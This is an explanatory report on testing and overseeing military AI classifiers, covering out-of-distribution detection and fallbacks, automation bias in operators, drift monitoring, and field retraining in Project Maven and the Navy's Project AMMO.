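When an OOD detector raises an alarm, the system can abstain (give no answer), hand the decision to a person, or switch to a safe mode with fewer functions. The right response depends on which error would do more harm.

| Use | Sensible response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting drone images | Show the frame to an analyst with a warning | Analyst time |
| Mine hunting | Treat the object as a possible mine | Slower search |
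| Guiding an attack drone | Hold fire and return control, or break off | Lost target or drone |
| Security screening | Search the bag by hand | Longer queue |

In imagery analysis, the system shouldn't discard a frame when it abstains, because the unfamiliar object may be the one analysts most need to see. But at 20 seconds each, the 630 alarms in the example would take an analyst three and a half hours to review, and analysts may stop looking carefully when most alarms are false.

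A drone in the last seconds of an attack may have no time to hand over control, so it needs an automatic response. Hodge and colleagues describe a design in which a program predicts the vehicle's next few states and switches to a separate safety controller if it predicts that one is dangerous. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 15 metres during a half-second delay, but they note that few studies report how long out-of-distribution (OOD) detection takes, and even fewer report the longest time it could take.

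The fallback must also work in the conditions that triggered it. If a drone abandons its attack because fog obscures its camera's view, it can't rely on that camera to find its way home. An enemy could trigger the fallback deliberately, for example by covering vehicles with strange patterns so that a weapon holds its fire. Holding fire is better than attacking the wrong vehicle, but testers should find out how easily an enemy can cause it.

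### Why the detector needs its own test

Out-of-distribution detectors can also fail under new conditions. Suppose engineers set a threshold that flags 5% of summer frames containing only familiar vehicles. Over winter farmland, ordinary trucks might get higher scores, and the same threshold might flag 30% of such frames. If 9,800 of 10,000 winter frames contain only familiar vehicles, the detector will raise 2,940 false alarms instead of 490.

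Published results can hide this problem. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, reports two error rates. One uses a threshold chosen from the test data so that it accepts exactly 90% of the known signals there. The other uses a threshold set beforehand on data from the original receivers. Only the second shows what would happen in the field, where a unit has no labelled data for adjusting its threshold.

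A tester should therefore fix the threshold before the test and measure both missed OOD inputs and false alarms in each new condition. Separate weather sets like those Ngu and colleagues built would help show which kinds of weather cause false alarms. To test whether the system recognises new objects as OOD, the tester can withhold several vehicle types from training, one at a time. Each withheld type counts as only one trial, as a held-out region does.

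Hodge and colleagues treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as one part of a safety argument. Safety claims hold only within the operational design domain, so the argument must include evidence that the system can recognise when it has left that domain. They criticise researchers who treat an OOD detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since even a 1% failure rate could lead to serious harm. They want developers to trace the effects of an error through the whole system.

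In the example, 60 of the 10,000 frames are OOD but raise no alarm, and the classifier gets about 30 of them wrong. In an image-sorting tool, those 30 errors add little to the hundreds it makes on familiar frames, but in a munition any one of them could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. The munition would therefore need another safeguard, such as a person who confirms each target. Retraining the classifier changes its features and scores, so developers must reset the OOD detector's threshold and test the detector again.

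## Can operators, monitoring and retraining catch what testing missed?

A person who confirms each target can catch an error that both the tests and the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector missed. After fielding, an army can also monitor the system for signs of trouble and retrain it on new data. All three safeguards work best against errors that somebody can see, such as a false alarm, which puts a box on a screen. They are weaker against a missed launcher, because the system displays nothing for anyone to review.

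### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may accept the system's wrong answer, or overlook something because the system didn't flag it. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture showed everything they needed to check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8%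 of the time and the public about 18%.

Cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44% of the trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description, so the claim of testing couldn't help cadets judge it, although Kahn and colleagues consider their response well-calibrated trust. A unit could be misled in the same way if it hears that its detector is "proven" when the detector was tested only in summer.

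Two other military studies found little sign of automation bias. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 Australian trainee officers watched 20-second clips of a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object and had to shoot or hold fire. The clips had correct AI labels, wrong ones or none, and the labels made no significant difference. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Only 27 people saw the blurred clips, in which labels should matter most, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

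The largest study used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the study's researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detail. This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a machine recommends, but it doesn't show that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Extra detail might make even a wrong target more convincing.

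Results from medicine are much worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

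The radiologists may have done worse because their images were harder to judge and they had first learned to trust the system. The Australian trainees could usually see the object for themselves and soon saw the AI make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with variably accurate ones. That is a problem when a detector leaves its training conditions, because operators will trust it most after it has worked all summer, just before the first snow.

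### Reviewing one image at a time

A reviewer adds protection only by using evidence beyond the detector's box and confidence score. For a possible launcher, that means the original image at full resolution, the surrounding frames, and earlier pictures of the same place or data from another sensor. The reviewer should also know how the detector has performed in the current weather, and must be able to reject its output without being penalized for slowing the mission.

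Checking must also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that supposedly came from an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when doing so took extra effort.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of the launcher classifier's false alarms but also 5% of the real launchers. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers.

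| Conditions and review | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no review | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Familiar, with review | 86 | 20 | 81% |
| New, no review | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| New, with equally good review | 57 | 99 | 37% |
| New, reviewer rejects only 70% of false alarms | 57 | 297 | 16% |

Review helps greatly in every case, but it doesn't restore the original performance. The last row is the most realistic for fog or snow, which make the images harder for both people and software to interpret. The reviewer also doesn't recover any of the 40 launchers that the classifier missed under the new conditions. To find those, someone would have to search the rest of the video, which the classifier was meant to make unnecessary.

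False alarms can also make people worse at searching. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to find tanks in simulated grassland using unreliable markers. Markers placed on houses by mistake hurt performance more than missing markers did, and errors hurt it more when the tanks were far away. Participants' trust ratings changed less than their performance, so asking operators whether a system helps them is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it.

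In a study of undersea threat detection (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*), alert participants did no better with automatic cues than without them. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A trial of human review should therefore include people at the end of a shift.

### Reviewing a long target list

A target list may combine images, intercepted messages and old records, so a reviewer checking an entry needs the source and date of each piece of evidence, not just one picture. At Minab, where a US missile struck a school, the building's label was apparently years out of date, and a sharp image of the building might not have revealed that.

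Time also limits human review. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI that produces 50 a day. The United States reportedly generated about 1,000 targets on the first day of its Iran campaign. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking that many would take 500 hours. To finish in one day, ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have about seven minutes for each target.

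Sources disagree on whether such hurried reviews have happened. The Israeli study, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, cites reports that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds are probably incorrect. They attribute the system's use to the confidence level that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a stricter confidence threshold would have made more difference than a change in review speed.

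The order of a list can influence reviewers too. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the ranked results of a fingerprint search. Examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's best match. A unit could give two reviewers the same targets in different orders and look at where they disagree. It could also plant some entries it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

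If there isn't time to check every entry properly, a thorough check of a random sample can estimate how many are wrong. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 would support a claim that fewer than 3% of the list is wrong. On a list of 1,000, that still allows up to about 30 wrong targets, which is acceptable for choosing places to photograph but not to bomb.

### Detecting drift

An OOD detector checks one input at a time, while a drift monitor checks for changes across many. The monitor can use the system's inputs, its outputs or labels that people confirm later.

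A monitor can check inputs as soon as they arrive, either by comparing the brightness, altitude or terrain of this week's frames with the training data or by counting out-of-distribution (OOD) alarms. If the alarm normally goes off for 5% of frames, 1,000 independent frames should produce about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of about seven. Eighty alarms would be strong evidence of a change, although a single alarm means little. Frames from the same flight resemble each other and so aren't independent, which is why the monitor should compare whole flights. It will also react to harmless changes, such as a new road surface that doesn't affect the detector.

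Outputs are equally quick to collect but can be deceptive. The launcher classifier might produce these totals for 10,000 vehicles:

| What has changed | Launchers found | False alarms | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Recall falls to 60%, false-alarm rate rises to 10% | 60 | 990 | 1,050 |
| Only recall falls, to 60% | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| The enemy brings twice as many launchers | 180 | 196 | 376 |

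A monitor would notice the second row at once. In the third row, the classifier misses four times as many launchers as before, but the total drops by only 30, and it commonly varies by about 17 by chance alone. The fourth row looks like a fault, although the classifier is working as well as ever.

Confirmed labels are the best evidence. Analysts can estimate precision within hours by checking a random sample of alarms, but recall is much harder to estimate. In the third row, 40 launchers are among the 9,742 vehicles that raised no alarm. An analyst who checks 500 of those vehicles at random will find about two launchers.

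In war, units often find out late, or never, whether a system identified a target correctly. Nobody may be able to visit the site of a strike in enemy territory, and the explosion may have destroyed the evidence. Units may record a successful decoy as a destroyed launcher. They also tend to investigate what the system flagged, so they learn about its false alarms but not its misses.

Automation bias can corrupt the labels as well. If analysts accept the detector's wrong answers and the monitor uses their decisions as ground truth, the detector will appear more accurate than it is. Some analysts should therefore label a sample without seeing what the detector reported.

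### When to test again or go back

A programme should decide before fielding which events call for action, because a unit in combat will be reluctant to switch off a tool it depends on. For the launcher classifier, the list might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New coefficients, alarm threshold, camera or processor | Test before use |
| Move to a region or season without test results | Test there, and have analysts check every detection until it passes |
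| OOD alarms or total detections outside their normal range on two flights | Label a random sample within a day |
| Precision or recall in the sample below the requirement | Restrict use and start retraining |
| New version worse than the old one on the same recent frames | Return to the old version |
| New enemy vehicle, decoy or netting | Repeat the red-team test |

Going back to the earlier version helps only if the update caused the problem. If snow caused it, the earlier version will probably fail too, and the unit needs to restrict the system or turn it off. The programme also has to keep the earlier version together with its own alarm threshold and out-of-distribution (OOD) settings.

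In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) say programmes should specify how they will monitor a model, decide when to retrain it and swap it for another. If a programme has no procedure for swapping models, testers following their checklist ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live testing. This is useful because a plan to update the system in the field gives little assurance until somebody has tried it.

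### Maven's first week

Project Maven is the best-known example of retraining in the field. Its team had labelled more than 150,000 images by December 2017, according to Allen (2017). The training video came from the Middle East, but the first deployment site had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals. The team updated the software six times in about eight days. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week.

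Analysts could start an update themselves. If the software marked a palm tree as a person, for example, the analyst pressed a button labelled "train AI", which saved the frames before and after the mistake. People outside the war zone relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the algorithm and the team sent it back. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) that this took about a day or less.

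Accounts of that first week differ. Government Executive places the trial in the Middle East, Floyd spoke of six retrainings in five days at Africa Command, and Manson places the first use in Somalia. They may all describe the same deployment, since the 2017 article withheld the exact location.

The rise from 60% to 80% is plausible but weak evidence. The article doesn't state who scored the software, on how many objects, or whether wrong detections counted against it. If the team tested the software on the same few places that supplied the new training frames, it may have partly memorised those places. Manson reports that analysts soon stopped using the first algorithms, which also suggests that 80% was less useful than it sounds. The partial recovery after retraining in Ukraine is no better documented.

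### Project AMMO

The US Navy applied the same idea to mine hunting. Project AMMO started in 2022 with five technology companies, and its software helps the Navy monitor, retrain and redeploy models that find mines in sonar data from underwater drones. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for proposals from small businesses, shows the need for this. It describes existing recognition software as built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and less able to tell targets from clutter in coastal waters.

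Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that deploying a new model had once taken six months but now took less than a week. They also said that the AI had halved the time it took to search the seabed and that missions needed ten fewer sailors. Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, says deployment takes two weeks and retraining time fell from 12 months to two weeks. The figures may cover different steps or dates, but in both accounts the time fell from months to weeks or less.

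The Navy evidently values the result. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reports that the work was expanding beyond mines. *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with Domino for software to use in the Strait of Hormuz, where it would help underwater drones learn about new mines in days.

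These figures measure how fast the Navy can change a model, and Bloomberg's report gives no mine detection rate before or after an update. A search could take half as long but miss more mines, so the Navy would need to run old and new versions over seabeds where it has placed dummy mines to compare how well they find them.

### What an update can break

Every update produces a new model. Maven's detectors changed six times in about a week, although Kane and Chaudhry say narrow systems "stay fixed", in contrast to generative models, which change constantly. Retraining a model on images of snow adjusts coefficients that it also uses in summer, so it can lose abilities it had before. Mixing old images into the new training data reduces this loss but doesn't rule it out.

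Engineers look for such losses with a regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same stored examples. The test should score each condition separately, because a gain in snow could offset a loss in summer in a combined score.

Comparing the versions example by example makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the old version finds 180 of 200 launchers in summer and the new one finds 170. With two separate sets of 200, a gap of that size could well be chance. On the same 200, the tester can count the launchers that only one version found. If the old version alone found b and the new version alone found c, the usual test statistic is

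(b − c)² / (b + c).

With b = 15 and c = 5, this gives 5.0. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally good, so the update has probably made the detector worse in summer.

Small losses can also add up. If each of six updates lowers summer recall by two points, no single drop may look serious, but the total loss is 12 points. The tester should compare each version with both the first approved version and the previous one. The tester should also include some new examples in the stored set each time and withhold them from developers, who could otherwise tune the model to them.

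Another option is to keep separate models for desert and snow, as Floyd expected Maven to do for different regions. This protects the desert model from changes made for snow, but operators may then choose the wrong model, particularly in a region that resembles neither. Even a successful update can mislead operators who have learned where the old version fails if the new one fails in different situations.

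### Can fast updates replace long tests?

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), Floyd argued for giving troops an "80 percent capability" and retraining it from the first day. There is a good case for this, because an enemy that changes its camouflage every month will outpace a model that takes six months to update.

The damage done before a correction is roughly

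extra errors per day × (days to notice + days to update).

Project AMMO cut the time between noticing a problem and updating the system from about 180 days to seven. If the Navy notices a problem at once, the number of extra errors falls by 96%. If it takes 90 days to notice, the total delay falls from 270 days to 97, and the extra errors fall by only 64%. Faster updates don't help the Navy notice problems sooner, and it may not learn that the system missed a mine until a ship hits it.

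Maven's original task suited fast updating unusually well. Analysts could see many of the mistakes on their screens, the team could correct them within about a day, and wrongly marking a palm tree did little harm. This was partly deliberate. Allen recounts that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives weren't at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous. Maven has since become part of a system that helps choose targets for strikes, where the first errors can kill people and may stay hidden for longer.

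A programme could therefore field an image-sorting tool after a short test in each main condition, if analysts label random samples and every update passes a regression test. A mine hunter would also need regular trials with dummy mines, because ordinary use reveals so few of its misses. A munition that chooses its own targets needs the full set of tests before it is fielded, and again after any update that could change what it attacks.
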